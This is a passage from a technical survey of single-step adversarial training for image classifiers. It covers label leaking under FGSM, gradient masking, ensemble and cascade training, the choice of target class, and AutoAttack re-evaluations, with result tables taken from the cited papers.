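The blog post plots the loss of its CIFAR-10 network along the FGSM direction. The loss rises, peaks and then falls, and by a budget of 6 it is lower than on the clean images. This is one informal experiment, but it measures the loss directly, and the curve has the shape the margin example predicts.

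Tramèr and colleagues measured how well a single step solves the inner problem of adversarial training. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, a single step toward the least likely class reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. On Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained version, it reached only 7%.

They also tried moving each image a small random distance before computing the gradient, while keeping the total change within the same budget of 16. This raised the error rate under the least-likely attack from 26.6% to 64.8% on the adversarially trained network, but only from 69.6% to 80.0% on the ordinary network. A two-step attack on the adversarially trained network reached 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one along the gradient at the clean image. This suggests that the loss curves most sharply very close to the image.

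The curvature develops during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared FGSM and PGD images throughout single-step training. At first, both raised the loss by similar amounts. Later, the PGD images had a much higher loss, and plots of the loss surface showed sharp curvature near the data.

Curvature alone does not explain label leaking. The ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues studied had badly misleading gradients, yet it was less accurate on images perturbed by its training attack than on clean images. Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy only if the attack step also corrects some of the model's mistakes.

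### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a single step computed from the true label changes the image in a simple, predictable way that the model can learn to recognise. The perturbed image then contains evidence about the label that the clean image didn't.

Unlike a least-likely step, an FGSM step adds evidence of the correct label, because its direction depends on that label even for the 11,700 validation images whose clean versions the FGSM-trained network misclassified.

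The blog post shows with a simple experiment that this dependence can be easy to detect. Its author computed the signs of the input gradients of a small network with random weights on MNIST. A linear classifier trained on these signs alone predicted the labels with about 96% accuracy (the post has "error", but its conclusion only makes sense for accuracy). According to the author, the logit gradients barely change between images of the same class, so images with the same label have nearly the same pattern of signs.

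Mądry and colleagues' experiments offer evidence from fully trained networks. They trained a standard and a wider network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a budget of 8, then tested each on FGSM images computed from itself and from other networks. The last two columns below use source networks of the same design as the one under test, trained separately from a different random initialisation:

| FGSM-trained network | Clean | FGSM images from itself | From another FGSM-trained network | From an ordinary network |
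|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.7% | 64.2% |
| Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 92.2% | 53.7% |

Both networks also gained accuracy on adversarial images computed from a separately trained FGSM network, so the useful pattern isn't specific to one set of weights. The perturbations are still strong enough to hurt a network that hasn't trained on them. FGSM images computed from a standard FGSM-trained network cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.7% to 74.0%.

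The FGSM-trained networks didn't learn to use every FGSM perturbation. FGSM images made from ordinary networks still greatly reduced their accuracy. This fits the idea that, during training, the attack gradually comes to produce perturbations the model can exploit, while the model learns to exploit them. Mądry and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test this idea, so it is an interpretation of their results.

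It could also explain why networks trained on least-likely steps sometimes classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Such a network could learn to infer the predicted class from the perturbation, and an FGSM test image contains the corresponding pattern for the true class, even when the network misclassifies the clean image. This is compatible with Na and colleagues' explanation that the gradient reverses along the attack direction, since learning to use the pattern would curve the loss surface.

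### Why multi-step attacks do not leak

Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared when they used an iterative attack, even though such attacks can also use the true label. They presume that the output of many steps is more diverse and harder to predict, so the model has no simple transformation to learn. Mądry and colleagues likewise write that FGSM produces "a very restricted set of adversarial examples" to which the network overfits, and they call this overfitting label leaking.

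In their table, both FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks overfit so completely that they scored 0.0% against seven-step PGD. The standard network trained on PGD scored 79.4% on clean images, 51.7% on FGSM images and 47.1% against seven-step PGD, so its FGSM score was not inflated.

The margin example suggests another reason: an attack with small steps can turn back when the margin stops falling. For the image with m₀ = 0.02 and steps of size 1, as in Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack, the first step reaches t = 1, where the margin is −0.01 and the model is already wrong. The slope is still slightly negative there, so the attack moves on to t = 2, where the slope is positive, and then turns back. It keeps moving between these two points and never reaches t = 8. Training on the resulting images would raise the margin inside the dip, so a curve that protects only the far end would not help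 the model.

The available evidence doesn't clearly separate the diversity explanation from the curvature one. Mądry and colleagues also tested the FGSM-trained networks on a version of FGSM that first makes a small random change to the image. Accuracy barely changed, at 90.4% for the standard network and 95.0% for the wide one, and both were still above clean accuracy. Label leaking therefore persists under some randomness at test time, which is mild evidence against explanations that depend on an exactly repeatable perturbation. The test doesn't show what more varied perturbations would do during training.

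### Other meanings of label leakage

The similar term "label leakage" also has meanings unrelated to adversarial training. In work on data contamination, it means that a dataset's inputs contain information about the answers that wouldn't be available in real use. For example, a hospital dataset might include a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis the model has to predict.

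In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and label leakage is a privacy failure in which one party infers another's private labels from the gradients they exchange. It is related to label leaking with FGSM because in both cases the gradient of the loss carries information about the label. In adversarial training, however, the model itself uses that information, which makes it look more robust than it is.

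## Attacking the predicted label or another class instead of the true label

A single-step attack leaks the true label because it uses that label, so the obvious remedy is to attack without it. Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing a network by attacking the label it predicts, or by changing its whole set of predicted probabilities as much as possible. For training, they recommend steps towards the least-likely class or a random class. Some later work also trained with the predicted label, although this had done badly in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments.

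### Testing with the predicted label

The predicted-label attack is FGSM with ŷ, the class the network ranks first on the clean image, in place of the true label:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, ŷ))

A network can't infer the true label from this perturbation, because the attack doesn't use that label. Moving an input away from a wrong prediction may still happen to make the network predict the true class, as in the earlier three-class example.

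Attacking the predicted label instead of the true label makes a difference only for clean images that the network misclassifies. The FGSM-trained ImageNet network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of FGSM images at a budget of 8. It must therefore have classified at least 65.3% of the validation images (76.6 + 88.7 − 100) correctly both with and without the attack, and it would also classify these correctly under the predicted-label attack.

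A score of 65% to 76% could be worthless as a measure of robustness, even though it would look plausible because it is below clean accuracy and well above the 37.9% of an undefended network. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues scored 0.0% against seven-step PGD, and changing the label in a single-step test would not have revealed this weakness.

### Changing the whole prediction

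The other recommendation for testing comes from virtual adversarial training, a method for reducing overfitting that Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. Its perturbation is the one that changes the network's output most, whatever the correct answer is:

r = argmax over r, with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε, of KL[ p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + r) ]

Here p(· | x) is the list of class probabilities on the clean image, and ‖r‖₂ is the length of the perturbation. The budget therefore limits the perturbation's total size instead of the change to each pixel. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL[p ‖ q] = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise.

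Kurakin and colleagues describe the same attack with the cross-entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, which exceeds the divergence by an amount that depends only on the clean image, so the same perturbation maximises both. The later journal paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), allows either measure.

An ordinary FGSM step on this objective leaves the clean image unchanged, because the divergence is at its minimum there and so its gradient is zero. The gradient of the loss on class c is ḡ − g_c, and the sum of these gradients weighted by p_c is ḡ − ḡ = 0.

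Miyato and colleagues therefore use the curvature. Close to the clean image, the divergence is about ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The best perturbation of a given length points along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction in which the divergence curves most. Computing that eigenvector exactly would take far too long for an image, so they approximate it:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
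2. Move the image a tiny distance ξ along d (10⁻⁶ in their experiments) and compute the gradient g of the divergence there.
3. Set r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

The gradient at that nearby point is roughly ξHd, so this is one round of power iteration, a standard way to turn an arbitrary vector towards the dominant eigenvector. Further rounds brought no substantial improvement.

This attack can perturb the input in a harmless direction. For a softmax classifier with logits that are linear in the input, H = Σₖ pₖ(gₖ − ḡ)(gₖ − ḡ)ᵀ. In the three-class example, every gₖ − ḡ is a multiple of (1, −1), so the eigenvector lies along that line, but H doesn't determine its sign, which depends on the random vector d. The perturbation (+0.7, −0.7) gives a divergence of 0.289 and causes a misclassification. The perturbation (−0.7, +0.7) gives almost the same divergence, 0.284, but leaves the prediction correct. A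 test with one random draw would miss the error about half the time.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, similarly cautions that the method is meant to create training images that smooth a model's output, not images that the model gets wrong.

In training, Miyato and colleagues add the divergence at r to the ordinary loss as a penalty. The penalty needs no labels, so they can also apply it to unlabelled images. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, it gave a test error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for the same penalty with random perturbations. Both error rates were measured on clean images, so they are evidence of less overfitting but not of robustness to attack.

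### Comparing attacks for training

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with nine kinds of single-step perturbation. After 90,000 training steps, they tested most of the networks with FGSM computed from the true label:

| Perturbation in training | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Random noise, ±ε per pixel | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
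| FGSM on the predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Step that makes the prediction less certain | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Step towards the least-likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| FGSM on the true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |

Label leaking inflates the result in the last row. The two targeted steps come next, and the 0.3-point gap between them is within sampling error. Compared with no adversarial training, they gained about 36 points at a budget of 16 and lost about half a point of clean accuracy. These results are the basis of the advice to train on the least-likely or a random class.

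The test uses the true label, which goes against the advice for testing. This may have raised the accuracy in the targeted rows as well. The network trained on random targets was more accurate at a budget of 8 than at 2, and its 76.5% at 8 is slightly above its clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of a least-likely-trained network under several single-step attacks. Under some of them, accuracy rose with the budget over part of the range, which they attributed to label leaking.

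The comparison omits two networks that Kurakin and colleagues tested with least-likely steps instead. These networks trained on the rescaled gradient rather than its sign. One version, which Kurakin and colleagues attribute to Miyato and colleagues, rescaled the gradient to a fixed overall length. It scored 22.5% at a budget of 16, worse than the 29.5% of an undefended network in another run. This is probably because the perturbations were so small that the network was in effect training on clean images. A total length of 16 spread over the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour image comes to about 0.03 per value.

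### Why the predicted label failed

Training on the predicted label gained only 3.3 points at a budget of 16, and the paper gives no reason. The network classified 76.4% of clean images correctly, and on those images the true-label test attack is identical to the attack it trained on. Its accuracy on attacked images was only 40.0%, so its own training attack must have fooled it on at least 36.4% of the validation set, or nearly half of the images it had classified correctly. The network had barely learned to resist the attack it trained on, so a difference between the training and test attacks doesn't explain the small gain.

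One conjecture is that wrong predictions make the attacked images less useful for training. When ŷ is wrong, the step pushes the image away from the wrong class, which can make the image easier to classify. Kurakin and colleagues introduced attacked images after 10,000 iterations on clean ones, when the network was presumably still wrong on many images, so the early attacks may have contributed little to training. This can't be the full explanation, because later in training most predictions would have been right and most of the attacked images would have been the same as FGSM's. Each row of the comparison also appears to come from a single training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

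Results on MNIST loosely fit the conjecture. Tramèr and colleagues trained several digit classifiers on FGSM examples computed with the predicted label, to avoid label leaking. For one design, this training reduced the error rate under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 from 64.7% to 2.2%. That network is wrong on only 0.8% of clean digits, so its predicted label is nearly always the true one, and training with either label is almost the same. On ImageNet, the two labels differ on about a quarter of the validation images.

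*PixelDefend* (2017) also used predicted labels in its adversarial training, for both FGSM and a multi-step attack, to stop the network from retrieving the true label. This was probably unnecessary for the multi-step attack, since Kurakin and colleagues found no label leaking with such attacks. Their ImageNet comparison suggests that using predicted labels with FGSM may have drawbacks.

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* rejects the advice to use targeted steps and trains on ordinary FGSM. It found that FGSM lowered accuracy more than least-likely or random steps did, both on an ordinary network and on networks trained on each of the three, and it argues that training needs the stronger attack. But FGSM isn't always stronger. The CIFAR-10 network that Na and colleagues trained on least-likely steps was less accurate under FGSM than under its training attack at a budget of 2 (86.0% against 88.3%),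 but more accurate at 16 (95.2% against 90.7%). On the FGSM-trained ImageNet network, FGSM raised accuracy. An attack's strength against an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to its strength against a network trained on it.

### No leak, but still no robustness

The least-likely-trained ImageNet network looks nearly as good under attack as on clean images, and it shows no leaking under its own attack. Kurakin and colleagues then tested it with multi-step attacks, after 140,000 iterations of training:

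| Attack | Network | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, towards the least-likely class | Adversarially trained | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| | Undefended | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, away from the true label | Adversarially trained | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| | Undefended | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The training improved accuracy by less than one point against the iterative least-likely attack at a budget of 16. The trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one against the untargeted attack at every budget.

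The iterative least-likely attack fooled the undefended network on 99.3% of images within the same budget, so the scores of 23% to 26% reflect the untargeted attack's failure to find many existing adversarial images, not partial robustness. Here the targeted attack is a much better test, even though the untargeted one pursues the training objective directly.

Kurakin and colleagues thought larger networks might help, so they trained versions with between half and twice the usual number of filters. In the largest, accuracy on single-step adversarial images approached clean accuracy, but no network came close to its clean accuracy under iterative attacks.

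They did see some protection in how seldom iterative examples transfer, that is, fool a network other than the one they were made to attack. They trained two copies of Inception v3 from different starting weights and attacked one of them at a budget of 16. Among the images that fooled that copy, 56% of those made with FGSM also fooled the other, but only 13% of those made with the iterative least-likely method did. An attacker who couldn't see a network's weights would therefore rely on single-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist.

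### Leaking without true labels

Na and colleagues dispute that removing the true label from training eliminates label leaking. They call leaking "a natural result of the adversarial training", and their main evidence is the network trained on least-likely-class examples, which was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

Na and colleagues attribute it to the gradient reversal along the attack direction described earlier. They looked for this reversal in three 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks: an ordinary one, one trained on least-likely steps, and one trained on the same steps with an added penalty that pulls the network's internal representation of an attacked image towards that of the clean image. The gradient's correlation with the original gradient fell faster when the image moved along the original gradient than when it moved in a random direction. The reversal appeared in the two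 adversarially trained networks, at budgets from about 1 to 3 without the penalty and from 1 to 4 with it. Because the gradients at FGSM and least-likely images are similar, training that bends the loss surface against one attack would also bend it against the other.

This is a reasonable account of how accuracy can recover along the step, but the evidence is limited. The correlations are averages over 128 images, they are only slightly negative, and they come from 20-layer networks, whereas the 95.2% came from a 110-layer network. A negative correlation also shows only that the loss has started to fall. For accuracy to exceed the clean level, the loss on many images has to fall below its starting value.

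The disagreement with Kurakin and colleagues is also smaller than it seems. The 110-layer network never trained on a perturbation built from the true label, but the FGSM test used one. When attacked with least-likely steps, the network's accuracy was 88.3% at a budget of 2 and 90.7% at 16, both below its clean accuracy of 92.3%. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' claim that leaking vanishes when the attack doesn't use the true label. But the results from Na and colleagues show that training with an attack that doesn't use the true label doesn't make FGSM a safe test afterwards.

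### The degenerate solution

The failure against multi-step attacks has a more general cause, the gradient masking described earlier, in which a network lowers its training loss by weakening the attack instead of resisting it. Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum. It can occur whether the attack uses the true label, the predicted label, the least-likely class or a random class, because each of these steps relies on a single gradient that the network can make uninformative.

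Their MNIST experiments show this after training on the predicted label. For each network, they divided the loss after one FGSM step by the loss after a strong iterative attack. A high ratio means the single step is a good approximation of the iterative attack.

| MNIST network | Ordinary training | Trained on predicted-label FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| A: convolutional | 17% | 0% |
| B: convolutional, with input dropout | 25% | 8% |
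| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% |
| C: convolutional, smaller filters | 25% | 0% |
| D: fully connected | 49% | 16% |

Input dropout deletes a random share of the pixels during training, which probably varies the perturbations much as a random start does. Network C misclassified only 3.7% of images under its own FGSM attack, but 29.3% when the adversarial images were made with an ordinary network of design B. Using the predicted label had dealt with label leaking, but the network still appeared more robust than it was.

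Tramèr and colleagues found that the attack itself had become worse, rather than the networks simply overfitting to their training images. The adversarially trained network's gradients had become a poor source of adversarial images, even for attacking other networks. On ImageNet, least-likely images made from an ordinary Inception v4 gave an ordinary Inception v3 an error rate of 43.8%. Images made from an adversarially trained Inception v3 gave it an error rate of only 36.4%, even though the two v3 networks share a design.

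### Training on perturbations from other networks

A network in training can weaken attacks computed from its own gradients, and one remedy is to take some of the attacks from networks it can't influence. Tramèr and colleagues call this ensemble adversarial training. They first train a few ordinary networks and freeze them. Half of the images in each batch are then attacked with a step towards the least-likely class. The gradient for that step comes from either a frozen network or the one in training, and the source changes from batch to batch.

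They tested the results on ImageNet at a budget of 16. The last column gives the highest error rate that any transferred attack caused, over single-step and multi-step attacks made on networks that had played no part in training:

| Network | Training | Clean error | Own least-likely step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| | Least-likely steps on itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
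| | Plus two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| | Plus three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| | Least-likely steps on itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| | Plus two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The frozen networks cut the worst transferred error by about 7 percentage points in both designs, while clean error rose by 1.6 points in one and 0.4 in the other. Adding a third frozen network barely helped against transferred attacks and left Inception v3 much weaker against single-step attacks computed on itself. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from separating the attack from the network being trained, and only slightly from more varied perturbations.

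Gradient masking also decreased. A least-likely step reached 13% of the loss of an iterative attack when training used two frozen networks and 18% when it used three, compared with 7% after training on the network's own steps and 19% in an undefended network. But the networks remained vulnerable to attackers who could see the weights. Their error rates under iterative attacks, and under least-likely steps after a random start, were about the same as those of the network trained only on its own steps, which misclassified 64.8% of images under the random-start attack.

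The method suited a contest in which attackers couldn't see the defences. In the first development round of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, the Inception ResNet v2 network came first of 70 submissions. It correctly classified 95.3% of attacked images, compared with 97.9% without attacks, on a set of images that was easy to classify.

Na and colleagues went a step further and took the outside perturbations from a network that had already had adversarial training, using an iterative attack. They call this cascade adversarial training. They compared it with ensemble training on 110-layer CIFAR-10 networks:

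| Training | Clean | FGSM, budget 16 | Iterative FGSM, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely steps on itself | 92.3% | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 72.9% | 21.1% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 33.4% |
| Cascade, with the penalty on representations | 91.5% | 69.1% | 42.5% |

With ensemble and then cascade training, the implausibly high FGSM score fell and accuracy under the iterative attack rose, as expected if the FGSM score had come from a distorted loss surface. Adding the penalty to cascade training raised both scores. Even the best of these networks was right less than half the time at a budget of 4, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

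Direct multi-step training has since overtaken both methods as a defence against attackers who know the weights. Tramèr and colleagues had already named it as the alternative, though it needs a lot of computation. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD was 45.8% accurate at a budget of 8 against twenty-step PGD, which also used its weights. That is a better score at twice the budget, though the comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ.

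A replacement that needs less computation came from the random-start attack. Tramèr and colleagues tried training on this attack with MNIST, using part of the perturbation budget for random noise and the rest for the gradient step. The network reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. The version that Wong and colleagues later made work on CIFAR-10 takes a larger gradient step after the noise and clips the result.

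The predicted-label fix is now largely unnecessary for testing because multi-step attacks can use the true label without the leaking that single-step training produces. One of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients.

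## Which target class to attack in single-step training

Kurakin and colleagues based their advice to train against the least-likely class on experiments with ImageNet networks whose batches were half clean images. Wang and Zhang tested that advice most directly by varying the target class and the random start separately. They trained six wide CIFAR-10 networks at a fixed budget of 8, on batches of only attacked images. Three trained on attacks that started from the clean image, one each with FGSM, the least-likely class and the most-confusing class. The other three trained on the same attacks with a random start.

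### The six networks

All the test attacks below are untargeted. FGSM and seven-step PGD start from the clean image, and the last column uses FGSM images made on an undefended network.

| Training step | Random start | Clean | FGSM | Seven-step PGD | FGSM from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Least-likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% | 80.9% |
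| Most-confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% | 84.3% |
| FGSM | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 88.0% |
| Least-likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% | 88.2% |
| Most-confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% | 87.1% |

The first row is an extreme case of label leaking. The network misclassified 4,480 of the 10,000 clean test images but only 90 of the FGSM images, so the attack corrected at least 4,390 of the network's mistakes. FGSM images generated from another network did not have this effect.

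The network trained with least-likely targets also showed false robustness, as discussed earlier. Adding FGSM perturbations corrected at least 530 of its 740 mistakes on clean images. The network did keep a high clean accuracy, plausibly because a least-likely step doesn't use the true label, so the network still had to learn to classify the image. The network trained with FGSM could instead take the label from the perturbation and neglect the image.

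Without a random start, only training against the most-confusing target left any robustness to PGD. We might expect this target to leak less than FGSM because, when the network misclassifies an image, the most-confusing step only reinforces the prediction. The perturbation then reveals at most that the prediction is wrong, not which class is right, whereas an FGSM step on the same image depends on the true label. This difference doesn't explain why the network also resisted PGD, and with only one network per row, the result may be partly due to chance.

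Adding a random start raised accuracy against PGD by 46.4 points for FGSM, 34.1 for the least-likely class and 9.2 for the most-confusing class. With the random start, FGSM and the most-confusing target differed by 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.5 points on 10,000 images. The least-likely target was about 12 points worse than either.

Against FGSM, the network trained on the most-confusing class with a random start scores 6.8 points higher than its FGSM-trained counterpart. Against 20-step PGD, the two score 43.4% and 42.9%, so a single-step test can make the choice of target class look important when it isn't.

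Random noise in the test attack also weakened the leak. When the FGSM test began from a random point in the budget, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 68.6% for the first network in the table and from 97.9% to 86.2% for the second. Mądry and colleagues had seen almost no difference when they added a small random change to the image before an FGSM step, but a start drawn from the whole budget disturbs the perturbation more. The first network still scored above its clean accuracy, so some of the pattern survived the random start.

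### Why least-likely training was weaker

Wang and Zhang suggest that the least-likely step trains a weak network because it is a weak attack. A small change can seldom turn an image into one of a visually very different class. They tested this by running all three steps on each of the three networks that had trained with a random start. These are the scores when the attack itself starts from the clean image:

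| Network trained on | Clean | FGSM | Step towards the most-confusing class | Step towards the least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.8% | 55.8% | 55.4% | 75.5% |
| Least-likely class | 91.4% | 46.6% | 44.0% | 70.7% |
| Most-confusing class | 89.9% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 80.1% |

On every network, the least-likely step reduced accuracy by less than half as much as FGSM. On the FGSM-trained network, for example, it reduced accuracy by 14.3 points, compared with 34.0 for FGSM. The drop from the most-confusing step was within 2.6 points of FGSM's on every network, as expected from the softmax gradient when there are few classes.

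The network that used least-likely steps was therefore trained on mild images. It scored 76.4% under its own training attack, including the random start, 15.0 points below its clean accuracy. The FGSM-trained network scored 63.6% under its own attack, 26.2 points below clean. Milder training images are also consistent with the least-likely network's slightly higher clean accuracy, but that 1.6-point gain does not make up for scoring 12 points lower against PGD.

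Another of their experiments shows that a stronger training attack doesn't always make a network much more robust. They compared seven PGD steps of size 2 with two steps of size 8. The two-step attack was slightly weaker, leaving the network trained with seven steps at 53.0% accuracy, compared with 51.2% under the seven-step attack. Yet training on either gave nearly the same robustness under 20-step PGD, 46.7% for two steps and 47.6% for seven. This is compatible with the least-likely step result if a training attack has to be much weaker before robustness drops substantially. The gap in strength between the least-likely step and FGSM was around 20 points, compared with under 2 points between the two PGD settings.

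Together, the most-confusing target and the random start prevented label leaking at a training budget of 8, but not at larger budgets. Wang and Zhang found that one-step training with their method leaked labels again at budgets of 12 and 16 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The same thing happened on ImageNet at a budget of 16, where they switched to two steps.

### Changing the label as well as the image

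The method that Wang and Zhang propose also alters the label that the network trains on, which is why they call it bilateral. An ordinary label puts all its weight on the true class. Theirs moves a share ε_y of that weight to the wrong classes, in proportion to

−log p_k + log p_MC + γ

where p_k is the probability the network gives to class k, p_MC is the probability of the most-confusing class, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. Less probable classes get more, because weight on them raises the loss most, and the most-confusing class gets almost nothing. The share ε_y is as large as it can be while the true class keeps at least β times the weight of any wrong class. With their CIFAR-10 setting of β = 9, it lies between about 0.1 and 0.5.

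In the earlier three-class example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the label (1, 0, 0) would become roughly (0.899, 0.001, 0.100). The image moves towards class 2 while the label moves towards class 3. If all the wrong classes are equally probable, the rule reduces to label smoothing, an older technique that spreads a fixed share of the label evenly.

The altered labels produced far larger gains than the choice of target:

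| Training (single-step attacks use a random start) | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.8% | 42.9% |
| FGSM, smoothed labels | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Most-confusing class | 89.9% | 43.4% |
| Most-confusing class, smoothed labels | 91.1% | 53.3% |
| Most-confusing class, altered labels | 90.7% | 55.3% |
| Seven-step PGD | 88.0% | 47.6% |
| Seven-step PGD, altered labels | 86.8% | 53.2% |

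Replacing FGSM with the most-confusing target added half a point. Altering the labels as well added another 11.9 points, but it also added 5.6 points to PGD training, which has no target class. Without the label changes, neither single-step method quite matched the robustness of PGD training. The target seems to matter more with smooth labels, where the most-confusing network leads the FGSM network by 4.3 points. That lead would support using the most-confusing target if the scores with altered labels were reliable.

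Longer training and a smaller training budget raised the scores further. The best network, trained at a budget of 4 and attacked at a budget of 8, scored 66.9% under 20-step PGD and 63.7% under 100-step PGD. PGD training scored 47.2% under the 100-step attack.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the released version of that network, at the same budget of 8. For comparison, the table includes Wong and colleagues' network, which trained on FGSM with a random start, and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues:

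| Network | Reported by its developers | Untargeted PGD on cross-entropy | Targeted PGD, nine classes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-confusing class, altered labels | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 26.9% |
| FGSM with random start | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Seven-step PGD | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

The PGD columns here use AutoAttack's automatic step size. The network with altered labels lost 40 points and fell well below the other two, which lost about 3 points each. A second network from Wang and Zhang with altered labels fell from a reported 58.6% to 29.4%.

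Their own checks had suggested that the network was robust. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% under PGD with up to 1,000 steps. They also attacked their networks with adversarial images made on other networks, and because this was weaker than a direct attack, they concluded that gradient masking wasn't a problem. Square Attack would also have reassured them, since it left accuracy at 66.8%. Only the attacks that targeted particular wrong classes or used a different loss exposed the weakness.

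The altered labels may be the reason, because they train a network to spread some probability over many wrong classes. An untargeted step then follows a weighted mixture of the directions towards those classes, which may not point towards any one of them, while a targeted attack aims at one class at a time.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the margin loss, which follows only the runner-up class, left accuracy at 56.7% or higher in every version that Croce and Hein tried. Their own untargeted loss left it at 36.6%. That loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which favours images where one wrong class has a much higher logit than the others. The ordinary margin attack may have kept switching between wrong classes with similar logits, but nobody seems to have checked.

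AutoAttack's result is strong evidence against the gains from altered labels, but much weaker evidence about target classes, since this network also trained at half the test budget. A network trained on the original labels at a budget of 8 might have been as robust as the FGSM one. Nobody appears to have run AutoAttack on the six networks at the start of this section, and no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison of targets in single-step training. The case for or against the most-confusing class therefore still rests on PGD tests of 7 and 20 steps on single training runs.

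### The case for staying untargeted

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* preferred FGSM to targeted steps as the stronger attack, which agrees with Wang and Zhang's measurements for the least-likely class. But it compared FGSM only with least-likely and random targets, not with the one target that matches FGSM in strength.

Its main concern is gradient masking, since a network's final weights may simply produce poor attacks. It proposes saving a copy of the network after every epoch, making a set of FGSM images from each copy, and reporting the final network's lowest accuracy on any of these sets. An FGSM-trained network did much worse on images from its early copies than on those from its later ones.

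The training method uses the same idea. It saves a copy of the network whenever the training loss has dropped by another 0.2, and stops saving once the loss falls below 0.5. Each batch then contains clean images, FGSM images from the current network and FGSM images from one saved copy, with a new copy taking over every quarter of an epoch. This resembles ensemble adversarial training, but it needs no separately trained networks. These are the lowest accuracies over all the saved copies, for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

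| Dataset | Training | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 38.2% | 20.8% | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| | FGSM | 87.1% | 79.3% | 56.1% | 22.9% |
| | FGSM with saved copies | 89.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 20.8% | 11.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| | FGSM | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| | FGSM with saved copies | 70.8% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 67.4% |

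The gains are large, but every attack in the comparison takes a single step. The best network at a budget of 8 in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 survey kept 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and it had extra training data, so the 79.3% would very probably drop under a multi-step attack. The last row also meets *Gray-box Adversarial Training*'s own definition of label leaking, since accuracy rises from 65.4% at a budget of 8 to 67.4% at 16.

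Adding attacks from earlier copies may well make the training images more varied. But these results don't establish that untargeted steps train a more robust network than targeted ones, because the choice of FGSM was based on how much damage each step did, not on how well the resulting networks resisted PGD.

### Naming the target in the label

Random targets have a different attraction, which is that they cost less clean accuracy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, propose a method that pushes each image towards a random class with one targeted FGSM step and then mentions that class in the training label:

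y′ = (1 − ε) · y + ε · t

Here y and t are the ordinary labels for the true class and the target, and ε is the perturbation budget as a fraction of the pixel range. Because ε varies at random between 0 and 0.025 (about 6/255), the target gets at most 2.5% of the label. This is nearly the reverse of Wang and Zhang's rule, which gives almost no weight to the class that the attack aims for.

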